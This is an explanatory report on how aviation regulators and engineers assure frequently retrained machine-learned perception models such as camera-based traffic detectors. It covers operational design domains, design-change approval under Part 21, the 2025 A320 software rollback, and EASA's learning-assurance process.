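# Assuring safety-critical machine learning software that is released often and monitored in service

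## How a frozen perception model becomes part of an approved aircraft

Aircraft, cars and medical devices now contain software trained on examples instead of written rule by rule. A common kind is the perception model, which turns camera images or other sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a helicopter ahead and slightly to the left, getting closer. Before a company can put such software to a safety-related use in aviation, it must show the authorities that the result is acceptably safe. Engineers call this work assurance. Its methods were developed for products that seldom changed, but a company that trains perception models may want to replace a model several times a year because its engineers keep finding the model's mistakes in recordings from service.

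Camera-based traffic detection is a good example. A pilot flying by eye has to spot other aircraft in time to avoid them. The usual electronic aid, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), depends on compatible equipment in the other aircraft, which many small aircraft and drones lack. A camera can detect aircraft without that equipment. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) describes a detector of this kind in detail. The report is by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, the Swiss company that developed the detector.

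In the design that EASA and Daedalean analyse, a nose-mounted camera takes 12-megapixel images. Conventional software masks out the parts that show the aircraft itself, normalises the colour channels and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network then draws a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft and attaches a category and a confidence value. A tracker, which is also conventional software, links boxes from successive images into tracks, drops those that do not persist, and fills short gaps where the network missed an aircraft in a frame. The pilot's display receives the tracks. Only the network is machine-learned, and it handles one image at a time. The designers limited it to that job because the rest of the system is easier to analyse without machine learning.

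### Training, testing and freezing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A detector like this one can have around 100 million of them. To train it, the supplier gathers images in which the aircraft are already marked. An algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the marks and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which sets out the agency's early expectations of applicants, distinguishes three sets of data. Engineers use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to tune choices that training does not settle, such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set to measure performance on images not used in training. Careless reuse makes that measurement less reliable. If a supplier scores ten candidate models on the same test images and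 ships the best, its score is partly luck. EASA and Daedalean allow several models to be tested on the same set, but only under careful control.

The supplier then freezes the model, so its parameters stay fixed for as long as that version flies. EASA calls this offline learning, as opposed to online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting in operation. The frozen model still has to fit the aircraft's computer. EASA and Daedalean estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second needs roughly ten trillion arithmetic operations per second. Engineers commonly shrink the model by storing its parameters at lower precision or removing connections. Either step can alter the outputs, so test results from the training computers may not apply to the converted model, and the supplier has to verify it on the hardware that will fly.

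A release is one identified version of the software, frozen model included, that the supplier delivers for installation.

### The conditions the model must handle

Test results mean little without a statement of the conditions they cover, which is called the operational design domain (ODD). In EASA's usage, the ODD lists the operating parameters that matter to the machine-learned part, the range of each, how often values occur within that range, and how one parameter limits another. EASA uses a separate term, operational domain, for a coarser description of the conditions that apply to the whole system. A description such as "daytime, in good visibility" may be enough for a flight manual, but it is not detailed enough for deciding which images to collect. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe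 the ODD as the standard against which the supplier checks whether the data sets are complete and representative of later use.

At the system level, EASA and Daedalean specify that the traffic detector operates in visual flight by day, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft banked no more than 60 degrees. The conditions that determine whether a camera can detect an aircraft are harder to specify.

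- Light: a low sun can blind the lens and hide whatever is in front of it. Brightness and contrast are measurable, and engineers can measure them region by region, since one corner of an image may be unusable while the average looks normal.
- Weather: haze, cloud, rain and snow change both the target and everything around it.
- Range: the report reproduces a 12-megapixel image in which a distant helicopter covers a single pixel.
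- Background: a black helicopter stands out against bright sky and almost vanishes against dark ground.

Correcting the image beforehand has limited benefit. Software can brighten a dark image to the normal level, but the result may still hold less information than a picture taken in good light.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often state sensible ranges for single parameters, but that the links between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something like weather. The operational design domains (ODDs) that experts write therefore tend to be incomplete. *AutoODD* (2025), a study of automated testing that uses camera-based traffic detection as one of its cases, explains that this matters for safety because a model may do well in each condition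 separately and fail only in a particular combination of weather, season, cloud and terrain.

A well-known data set may not match even a clear ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports checking this for a model that finds runways in images taken during landing. Of 12,212 training images in a public data set, 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside the ODD for the task, and the researchers discarded the rest before training.

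### Why frozen software can still get worse

Frozen software does not wear out. Give it the same image twice and it returns the same answer twice, right or wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, draws the consequence. If the answer to each input is fixed, the model's failure rate depends on how often the inputs it gets wrong turn up:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

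The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the model's output for x is incorrect and 0 if it is correct, and Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs. Freezing the model fixes 1(x), but Pr(x) can still change because it depends on the operating environment.

In a made-up example, a detector misses 1 in 1,000 aircraft against clear sky and 20 in 1,000 against ground with patches of snow. If a tenth of encounters are against snowy ground, it misses 2.9 in 1,000 overall. If the operator then moves some aircraft to a mountain base and the snowy share rises to three tenths, the same software misses 6.7 in 1,000, more than twice as many.

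Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in service and the data its developers used. In the example, the shift stayed inside the ODD and changed only the mix. Other shifts take the aircraft outside the stated ranges, as when a flight runs late and it gets dark, which a simple check of the time would catch. A shift is harder to notice when it involves what EASA calls a novelty, meaning data that lie inside every stated range but would have fallen outside if the ODD had included a parameter its writers did not think of. Wildfire smoke might be a novelty for an ODD that specifies visibility and cloud but not the colour of the haze. EASA expects the developer to analyse novelties and, where appropriate, extend the ODD to include them. For a frozen model, that may well mean a new release.

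### One release, from supplier to operator and back

Three kinds of company handle a release. The supplier trains the model, the integrator builds it into equipment that an authority approves, and the operator flies the aircraft that carry it. Daedalean, for example, has worked as a supplier with the aircraft electronics makers Honeywell Aerospace and Avidyne. One of the companies, often the integrator, is the design approval holder, which means it holds the authority's approval of the design and is responsible for the design's safety in service.

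The supplier finishes by delivering the software, its version number, the ODD and the test results. The integrator then has to make the detector work with the rest of the aircraft. In EASA and Daedalean's design, the aircraft sends the detector its height above ground so that output stops below 300 feet, where traffic on the ground would set off false alerts. The wider collision-avoidance system merges the camera's tracks with those from TCAS, and the display gives the two kinds different symbols. A status signal has to reach the pilot when the detector is not working.

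These connections are one reason a new model cannot simply replace the old one. For example, a tracker may use the network's confidence values to decide which detections to trust. Ideally, about 70% of the detections given 70% confidence are correct. Modern networks often deviate from this, and two versions may deviate differently. A tracker with thresholds set for the old model could then confirm false tracks too readily, or real ones too late, even if the new network is more accurate on single images.

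After installation, the equipment or the pilots record what happens in flight. The supplier receives the images, tracks and pilot reports, and its staff label the aircraft in the images and add the useful images to the data sets. The detector's log has no entries for aircraft it missed, so someone has to find them by going through raw images or comparing the tracks with another source such as TCAS.

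Most of the reasons to release often come from the returned data. Some are mistakes that the supplier now knows how to correct. EASA and Daedalean, for example, mention a model that consistently classified traffic cones as helicopters. Others are gaps in the training images, such as a region or season they barely covered. A partner may also switch to another camera, whose images differ in ways a person would hardly notice. Customers also want a wider ODD, for instance one that includes flights closer to sunset, and this requires new data and usually a new model.

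Retraining, however, can change every parameter in a model at once, so a release that corrects how the model handles traffic cones may fail on an aircraft that the previous release handled correctly. Engineers call this a regression. When EASA and Daedalean finished their joint study in 2021, they listed retraining after certification among the questions not yet addressed.

### Severity, target probabilities and assurance levels

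How much proof an authority wants depends on what a failure could do. Safety engineers start from failure conditions, which are states of the whole aircraft rather than faults in a component. *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, defines a failure condition as one that affects the aircraft or people and to which one or more failures or errors contribute, taking into account the phase of flight and outside circumstances. For example, EASA and Daedalean rate the failure of a traffic detector as minor if the detector stops working and alerts the crew. If it stops without warning, or gives misleading output that the crew does not notice, the failure is major when no traffic is near and hazardous when another aircraft is on a collision course, because the pilots may not see the threat in time.

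Those ratings are based on the assumption that the detector only advises a pilot, who keeps looking out of the window as carefully as before. The pilot is less likely to do so after the detector has worked well for months. When the detector's tracks are used to steer an autonomous aircraft directly, EASA and Daedalean rate a silent loss as catastrophic if a threat is present.

Each class has a target, which is an average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times the condition is likely to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the hours they fly. The targets for small aircraft come from the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which pairs them with development assurance levels (DALs). An item's DAL, from A (the strictest) to E, sets how rigorously a company must develop it. The table gives the highest allowed probability per flight hour and the usual DAL for a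 primary system, at the two ends of the small-aircraft range.

| Severity | Typical effect | Light single-engine aeroplane | Commuter aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, DAL D | 10⁻³, DAL D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁴, DAL C | 10⁻⁵, DAL C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injury to an occupant | 10⁻⁵, DAL C | 10⁻⁷, DAL B |
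| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁶, DAL C | 10⁻⁹, DAL A |

Large airliners have the same probability limits as the commuter class. The looser limits for light aircraft come from accident history. The FAA estimated that light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, and that failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. That gives 10⁻⁵ fatal accidents per hour from all system failures together. The FAA assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane, so it set the limit for each at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Less severe conditions are allowed to be more frequent, and the limit for hazardous ones is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

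The probability and the DAL both follow from severity, but they do different work. A pump breaks at random, and its maker can estimate how often. A mistake in conventional software is there from the day of release, so aviation practice has given software no failure probability at all. A DAL demands disciplined development instead, on the reasoning that a stricter process leaves fewer mistakes behind. Pai expects machine-learned components to need both, a DAL for the way the company develops them and a numerical target for the way they perform. (EASA, for now, accepts machine learning only below DAL B.)

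A safety target per flight hour also can't be compared directly with an error rate per image. Pai works through the example of a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs on the airfield. The system confirms a sign once enough images in a run of twelve contain a detection, so it can still confirm the sign after a few misses. The tracker in a traffic detector gives similar protection against occasional misses. This protection is weakest when the errors have a common cause, since a frozen model that misses a dark helicopter over dark trees in one image is likely to miss it in the next.

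### A running example

In this invented example, a supplier develops a camera-based traffic detector to DAL C to advise pilots of light single-engine aeroplanes. The closest real counterpart is Avidyne's PilotEye, for which Daedalean also gives DAL C. The supplier has three integration partners with equal fleets, and their customers fly a total of 200 aircraft for 500 hours a year each. The supplier issues four releases a year, and for simplicity every aircraft receives a new release on the same day.

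| Quantity | Whole fleet | Each partner |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 200 | about 67 |
| Flight hours per year | 100,000 | about 33,300 |
| Flight hours per release | 25,000 | about 8,300 |

The target is no more than 10⁻⁵ hazardous failures per flight hour, the FAA's limit for this class of aeroplane. The limit for the same failure on heavier small aircraft is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, in some classes at the same DAL, so a partner in that market may need a detector ten or a hundred times more reliable. Even a rate of 10⁻⁵ is hard to observe. A detector that exactly met it would produce an average of one hazardous failure a year across the whole fleet, or one every four releases, so most releases would have none.

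Four groups would assure these releases in different ways. Aviation authorities such as EASA and the FAA treat each release under their existing rules as a change to an approved design, which needs approval before it flies. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can approve a predetermined change plan, in which a manufacturer describes later changes and how it will test each one. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application. Engineers who follow ASTM International's standard F3269 would contain the model with a runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs or outputs during flight and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. Self-driving car safety engineers, many of them guided by the standard UL 4600, would keep a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.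 They would revise it as evidence arrives from the field.

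## Approving each release as a design change under existing aviation rules

Manufacturers were replacing software in approved aircraft long before neural networks were considered for flight, and the rules they follow are still in force. On the first view, these rules are also sufficient for a traffic detector. For each release, the company works out what the change affects, tests those parts, classifies the change and obtains approval. Whether this can work four times a year depends on the details, which are easiest to follow for conventional software because regulators wrote the rules with it in mind.

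### What the software standard requires

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which is equivalent to its European edition, ED-12C. Companies don't have to use the standard. EASA accepts it as one way to comply with the regulations in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), but a company that prefers another way must show that it is equally safe. The FAA has a matching circular.

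DO-178C mostly lists objectives and describes the evidence needed to show that a company has met them. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for airborne software, counts 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification. All 71 apply at DAL A, 62 at DAL C (the level in the running example), and 26 at DAL D.

Engineers first write requirements for what the software must do, then refine them until a programmer could write the code without asking further questions. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. These links provide traceability, which engineers use in both directions to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

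Verification combines reviews, analyses and tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At DAL C the tests must execute every statement. At DAL B they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision, and at DAL A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that no test reaches suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

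Configuration management covers everything that went into a release, from requirements and source code to the compiler and the test results. The company versions each item and controls changes so that it can rebuild the same release years later.

Configuration management works well for a frozen model, but the coverage measurement is almost useless. A single image can exercise nearly all the code that runs a network, because that code is a short series of multiplications and additions repeated billions of times. The parameters determine the network's behaviour. Engineers can trace an output of conventional software back through documented logic, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, but a trained model's outputs depend on relationships that nobody programmed. No one can trace one parameter out of 100 million to a requirement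 about helicopters. Learning assurance, which covers the data and the training process, is meant to fill that gap.

### Where the requirements come from

DO-178C starts from system requirements that somebody else has set, so a company can follow it perfectly and still build the wrong thing. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers how those requirements are set and refers developers to DO-178C for the software itself. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, by the requirements-tool vendor Jama Software, safety engineers first give each aircraft function a DAL. Each piece of hardware or software that carries out the function then receives its own level. For software, that level determines which DO-178C objectives apply.

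For a traffic detector, engineers turn a requirement to warn the pilot a certain number of seconds before a collision into a detection range for the camera and a maximum delay for the tracker. The safety engineers also need to know about software design decisions that no system requirement covers. For example, a programmer may decide that the tracker will drop its oldest track when its memory is full, but that track may be the aircraft that is about to hit.

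ARP4754B also tells companies to sort the elements of a modified system into four categories: new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected. The "affected" category is easy to overlook. A partner's cockpit display may not change by a single byte and still need testing, because it now receives different tracks. (The FAA's circular on the subject formally recognises only the previous revision, ARP4754A. EASA has recognised the new one in several guidance documents, according to Jama Software.)

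### One change, step by step

Suppose pilots report that other aircraft briefly vanish from the display. The supplier traces the problem to the tracker rather than the network. When a target passes behind a part of the image that the software masks out, the tracker fills the gap for up to three images, or half a second, and then deletes the track, but some targets stay hidden for longer.

The first step is to write a problem report that identifies the release and describes the fault and its effect. Companies keep a report for every known fault, and EASA (2022) treats managing these reports as part of ensuring that a product is safe when the agency approves it.

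The engineers propose to fill gaps of up to six images instead, and they first carry out a change impact analysis. Following EASA's guidance, they identify the release on which the new one will build, the problem reports it will close and any new functions. They then review the software level, tools, processor, configuration data, interfaces, requirements, design and code, as well as unedited items that the change affects. In this case, false tracks will also last longer, and a real aircraft that turned while hidden will reappear further from its predicted position. More tracks will be active at once, so the computer may need more time per image.

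The engineers use this analysis to decide what they must verify again. They rerun the tests for deleting tracks, for false alerts and for timing on the aircraft's computer. They leave out the tests for cutting images into tiles, because that code doesn't depend on the tracker. Leaving tests out is justified only if the analysis is correct. The engineers can leave out fewer tests for a retrained model, because every parameter may have changed.

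The new release gets its own part number. EASA expects anyone who loads software into installed equipment to be able to check that number afterwards. The equipment must also detect a corrupted or partial load and prevent loading in flight. The operator can therefore know which release each aircraft carries.

### Minor or major, and who approves

The change still needs approval, and the route depends on whether it is classed as minor or major. The certification rules are called Part 21 in both Europe and the US. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* opens the European chapter on design changes, which defines a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The US regulation, 14 CFR 21.93, uses almost the same words.

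EASA's guidance is more specific. A change should count as major if, among other things,

- it affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic;
- the company shows compliance by a method that EASA has not previously accepted for that kind of change;
- it needs a considerable amount of new evidence;
- it alters the operating limitations.

A further test applies to software whose failure would be major or worse. Almost any change to the executable code counts as a major change at DAL A or B, but at DAL C only a deep change to the code does, such as re-engineering the software for a new processor.

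Each of the four releases a year is major unless EASA agrees otherwise, because misleading output from the detector can be hazardous and a retrained model affects that output. This condition, the first on the list, applies at every level, so a supplier working to DAL C would gain little by arguing that retraining does not count as deep. On a strict reading, even the tracker correction is major. The guidance lets a company ask for reclassification, and the change of one setting is a good candidate.

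Another argument for leniency is that a retrained model runs on the same code and differs only in its parameter values. At DAL A and B, EASA exempts a change that only varies a parameter value within a range that the company has already verified. The exemption makes sense for the tracker's gap setting, because engineers can test the shortest gap, the longest and several in between. But when 100 million parameters act together, engineers learn almost nothing about the combination from knowing that each value is in a familiar range.

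| | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | EASA, or an approved design organisation by its own privilege | EASA, or an approved design organisation for certain kinds of change |
| United States | The company, by a method the FAA accepts | The FAA, or company staff whom the FAA has authorised to act for it |

An approved design organisation is a company that has shown EASA it has the people, procedures and internal checks to judge its own designs. In return, it may classify changes and approve minor ones itself. Since 2019 it may also hold a privilege to certify certain major changes. The reasons given in the recital are experience with the earlier privileges and the wish to reduce administrative burden (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019). If a company has no such approval, EASA has to approve even its decisions about which changes are minor, and the company's procedures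 must explain how it controls changes that begin with a subcontractor, which for the detector would be the supplier.

The US system gives companies similar freedom in practice, but on a different legal basis. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside the company makes findings on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA supervises that unit.

In Europe, only the holder of the aircraft's type certificate may apply for a major change to that certificate. Anyone else needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change to the aircraft. An integrator that does not build aircraft would normally hold one for the detector's installation and have later major releases approved as changes to it. With three partners and four releases a year, this would mean twelve approvals a year.

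EASA does not necessarily examine each major change closely. In its application, the company proposes how far the agency will be involved, based on how likely it is that the company has missed a non-compliance and how much harm that could do. A familiar change from an experienced company can therefore get a lighter review. Still, the rules come from an industry that changes its designs less often. An application stays valid for three years for a small aircraft and five for a large aeroplane, while the supplier would issue twelve releases in three years.

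### Duties after approval

The design approval holder's obligations continue for as long as the design is in service. Under point 21.A.3A of the European rules, the holder must run a system to collect, investigate and analyse reports of failures and other occurrences. It must tell EASA about any that have caused or may cause an unsafe condition, normally within 72 hours of recognising the possibility. It must then investigate the cause and report what it proposes to do.

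Under point 21.A.3B, EASA issues an airworthiness directive if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. The directive is a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict those aircraft. The holder must propose the remedy and, once EASA has approved it, send instructions to the operators.

The US rule, 14 CFR 21.3, has a shorter deadline and a narrower scope. The holder must report within 24 hours of determining that a defect has led to one of thirteen listed events, such as a fire, an engine failure or interference with the flight controls. A missed aircraft is not on the list, but if an investigation shows that a product is unsafe because of its design, the FAA can require the holder to report its findings and planned corrections.

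### The A320 rollback of November 2025

A recent case involving conventional software tested these duties on a very large fleet. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when it pitched without a command from the crew and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the US investigators' account on the search site NTSB Reports (2025).

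The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control pitch and roll. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data essential to the flight controls. High-energy particles constantly strike airliners, and a single particle can flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1. Designers usually protect critical functions by having several channels compute the same result and rejecting any that disagrees with the majority, or by storing several copies of important values.

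EASA attributes the weakness to a software update, standard L104. Daniels (2026), who helped to write DO-178C, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check. Daniels offers this only as a guess, because the US investigation was still open and Airbus had released no more details.

EASA and the FAA both issued emergency directives on 28 November. From the next day, operators had to replace L104 with the earlier standard, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done, as EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) records. That later directive keeps the ban on L104 and also lets operators install newer versions.

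About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus counted fewer than 100 still to modify. ch-aviation reported that the work on newer aircraft essentially meant reversing a recent update, which took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, at a cost of $255. The directive covered 2,007 US-registered aeroplanes, of which about 550 might need the work.

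Although no machine learning was involved, the case gives a rough measure of how fast the existing system can act. Operators corrected almost the whole fleet in three days, but getting from the event to the directive took 29 days, even though people had been hurt, the aircraft carried flight recorders and the investigators could examine the computers. In the running example, 29 days is nearly a third of the time before the next release, and the fleet would fly about 7,900 hours in that period.

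The three days were possible because operators had an earlier approved version to return to and knew which aircraft carried the new one. A supplier of perception models can arrange the same, but has to plan for it, because the old model may no longer suit a partner's system if the partner has changed its camera or retuned its tracker for the new model. A rollback also brings back every mistake the new release had corrected.

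### The case for approving every release

Supporters of the first view can point to the A320 case, even though the update had been approved before it caused trouble. No process catches every error before release. Under the approval system, each aircraft had a known configuration, a company had a duty to investigate, and an authority could order a correction overnight. These arrangements would be just as useful for a perception model.

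Retraining is another reason for a rule that presumes a change is major until the company shows otherwise. When a programmer changes one setting in a tracker, there are good reasons to think that most of the software behaves as before, but nobody can say this of a retrained network without testing it. Such a rule also makes the integrator examine the whole installation, including the tracker.

The delay may also be smaller than critics assume. Part 21 sets no minimum time for an approval. Approval of the first retrained release would be slow because EASA would have to accept new methods. By the fifth, the methods would be familiar and the agency could reduce its involvement. An integrator with a good record might eventually obtain the privilege to certify such releases itself, as approved design organisations already do for certain other major changes. That would allow quarterly releases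 without new legislation. But it would be a new use of the privilege, and EASA would need a reason to trust a company's judgement about models whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Waiting for approval carries a safety risk. For every month that a finished correction waits, the fleet in the running example flies about 8,300 hours with a fault that the supplier knows how to fix. Expensive approvals also encourage companies to save up changes and release them together, which makes each release harder to analyse.

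### Small changes that add up

Approving releases one at a time can let small losses in performance accumulate, even if every approval is careful. Suppose the supplier compares each release only with the previous one and accepts up to 3% more missed aircraft, because its test set is too small to distinguish a smaller difference from chance. After twelve releases, misses could have risen by 43% (1.03¹² ≈ 1.43), even though every release stayed within the 3% limit.

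DO-178C offers some protection against performance eroding over successive releases, since every release must meet the written requirements. If the detector has to find 98% of aircraft at a given range, no series of releases may take it down to 97%. Performance can still erode in conditions that have no separate requirement. For example, a model may get steadily worse at finding dark helicopters over forest while its overall score improves.

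Aviation regulators address accumulated change through the changed product rule, point 21.A.101 in Europe and 14 CFR 21.101 in the United States. A modified aircraft can often keep the certification requirements that applied to the original design. If a major change is significant, however, the applicant generally has to meet the latest requirements in every area that the change affects. A change is significant when the product no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or when the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The authority considers the new change together with all relevant earlier ones, so a manufacturer cannot avoid newer requirements by dividing a redesign into small steps.

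Approving each release as a design change works well against a gradual change of purpose. Successive releases might extend the detector from advising a pilot in daylight to steering the aircraft at dusk. Once the original assumption that a pilot is watching no longer holds, the authority can take into account all the releases that led to that point.

The changed product rule is much weaker against a gradual loss of performance. It determines which requirements a product has to meet, so the authority could apply it correctly while the model got worse at something no requirement mentions. EASA's guidance on the rule concerns major changes, so a run of minor ones may attract no attention until a major one follows. The rule also has an exception for aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds, which include most light single-engine types. Applicants changing these aeroplanes can normally keep the original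 requirements unless the authority finds the change significant in a particular area and specifies newer ones. The supplier in the running example could detect the loss itself by testing each release against the first approved one as well as the latest, but the rule does not require this.

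## What the new aviation standards for machine learning require

DO-178C provides no useful way to check 100 million learned parameters, and submitting every retrained model for approval achieves little without convincing evidence about the model. Since 2019, regulators and standards committees have been working out what that evidence should be. Their documents add requirements for the data, the training and the trained model, but leave the approval process for design changes as it is.

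### Why learned parameters have no requirements of their own

In conventional development, people write every step from the first requirement to the code, so a reviewer can compare each step with the one before. With machine learning, engineers write only the earlier steps, and the training algorithm produces the rest. The resulting low-level design cannot be traced directly to the function's purpose, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the new standard.

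A better tracing tool would not solve this, because nobody can write the missing requirements. A helicopter's appearance varies too much with range, light and background for engineers to state in rules which patterns of pixels are helicopters. If they could, they would not need a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from the training instead of from written "shall" statements. In effect, each labelled image is a small requirement that specifies the output for one input. Wrong labels therefore make the requirements wrong, and gaps in the data, such as a season without images, leave them incomplete.

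Most of the new rules follow from using data in place of detailed requirements. A company has to control the data as strictly as it used to control the requirements. It also has to show that the model generalises, meaning that it works on inputs that were not among its training examples.

The ODD partly makes up for the lost traceability. The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA's latest draft guidance calls the ODD a "proxy". Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can show that the input was within the conditions for which they designed and tested the model. This is weaker evidence, because a model can be wrong about an image well inside its ODD.

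### From requirements to a verified model

Learning assurance is EASA's name for the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence in a trained model. The company must show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also generalise and be robust to small disturbances in its input.

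Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA's process for machine learning joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, the company designs and trains the model and verifies it on the training computers. In the second, it reproduces the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again.

The first V starts with a plan and a set of requirements. EASA expects the requirements to cover safety, performance, information security, interfaces, data recording and the detection of inputs unlike those the model was designed for. The engineers then work out the ODD in detail and add parameters that a pilot would not think of, such as blur from the vibration of the camera mount. The ODD's ranges are usually the same as those for the whole system or narrower, but in exceptional cases they can be wider if that improves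 the model. For example, a supplier might train on images taken at 70 degrees of bank so that the model performs better at the permitted limit of 60 degrees.

EASA also asks the company to set requirements for its data, including how accurate the labels must be, how it will trace each image to its origin, how it will prevent corruption in storage, and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be. Independence is easy to lose with video. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the model is tested on almost the same image it was trained on.

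During data management, staff collect, label and prepare images, divide them into the three sets, and verify the sets against these requirements. They look for gaps in coverage of the ODD and for rare combinations of conditions. A set with many images of snow and many of low sun may contain hardly any with both.

The company next documents the hardware, software libraries and settings used for training, so that it can later explain how it produced a given model. EASA requires the company to qualify its training tools only if it wants to use the training process itself as evidence. Qualifying them means demonstrating separately that they work correctly. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the preferred approach is to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the fixed model it produces.

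The engineers then verify the trained model on data that was not used to train it. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, which is a limit, at a stated confidence, on how poorly the model performs on new inputs. The simplest kind is calculated from the test set. Suppose the detector misses 150 of 10,000 separate encounters at the required range, or 1.5%. A standard statistical calculation gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.7%, so the model meets a requirement to miss no more than 2%. The calculation assumes that the test set has the same mix of conditions as real flying and that the encounters are independent, so 10,000 successive images of one helicopter would count as little more than one encounter.

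Such bounds are much harder to obtain for the strictest targets, and researchers are still working on practical methods. EASA's MLEAP research project has studied how to demonstrate generalisation, robustness and data completeness.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

The second V begins with a description of the frozen model's mathematical operations, the order in which they run and the value of every parameter. The description leaves out everything to do with training. The software engineers use it as their specification and build the aircraft version under DO-178C.

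The two versions seldom agree exactly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a network does billions of additions. Storing the parameters at lower precision makes the difference larger. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes two obvious ways to deal with this. A company can repeat every verification step on the aircraft's computer, or it can reproduce the training software's arithmetic exactly, which is very expensive and must be redone whenever that software changes.

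They propose a cheaper method that treats the allowed error as a budget. For the largest error on the test data, it comes down to one inequality:

E(installed) ≤ E(trained) + D

The largest error of the version installed on the aircraft's computer can't exceed the trained model's largest error plus the largest difference between the two versions' outputs. Suppose a requirement allows the centre of a box to be up to 8 pixels from the true position, and the trained model is never more than 6 pixels off. If the engineers show that the installed version stays within 2 pixels of the trained one, they don't have to repeat the comparison with the correct answers for the installed version.

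Valot and colleagues derive similar budgets for other measures of error. In several industrial cases, they found that the installed models could keep the required properties at reduced precision. In detection, a tiny difference in confidence can determine whether a target is kept. If the tracker discards boxes below 50% confidence, a target that scores 50.1% in one version and 49.9% in another is lost in the second. Engineers therefore have to compare the scores before the threshold is applied and leave a margin for cases close to it.

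The conversion's error budget changes with each release. If a retrained model is off by up to 7.5 pixels instead of 6, it still meets the requirement but leaves only half a pixel of error for the conversion. Conversion software that worked for the last release may then fail for this one, even though it has not changed.

Once the model runs correctly on the hardware, the integrator tests it with the camera, tracker and display and checks it against the system requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that testing each piece of hardware or software alone cannot show whether an installed model is faithful to the trained one, so engineers can judge this only after integration.

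### What a retrained release repeats

The order of the process largely determines what the supplier has to redo. The table covers the most common case, in which the model is trained on additional images but the ODD, camera and computer stay the same.

| Step | Work for a retrained release |
|---|---|
| Plan | Reuse |
| Requirements, ODD and data requirements | Review, and revise if field data revealed a novelty |
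| Data management | Label and check the new images, then check the enlarged sets as a whole |
| Training | Repeat |
| Verification of the trained model | Repeat in full |
| Implementation | Convert the new model and reuse the code that runs it |
| Verification of the installed model | Repeat the comparison with the trained model, the timing tests and the integration tests |

The trained model must be verified in full, but the process documents and most of the conventional software can be reused. A change of computer affects mainly the second V. A change of camera means restarting almost from the beginning, since it alters the ODD parameters and may make part of the old data unrepresentative. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that an earlier certification does not automatically remain valid when the computer or the development environment changes. The company has to analyse the impact and decide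 which objectives to meet again.

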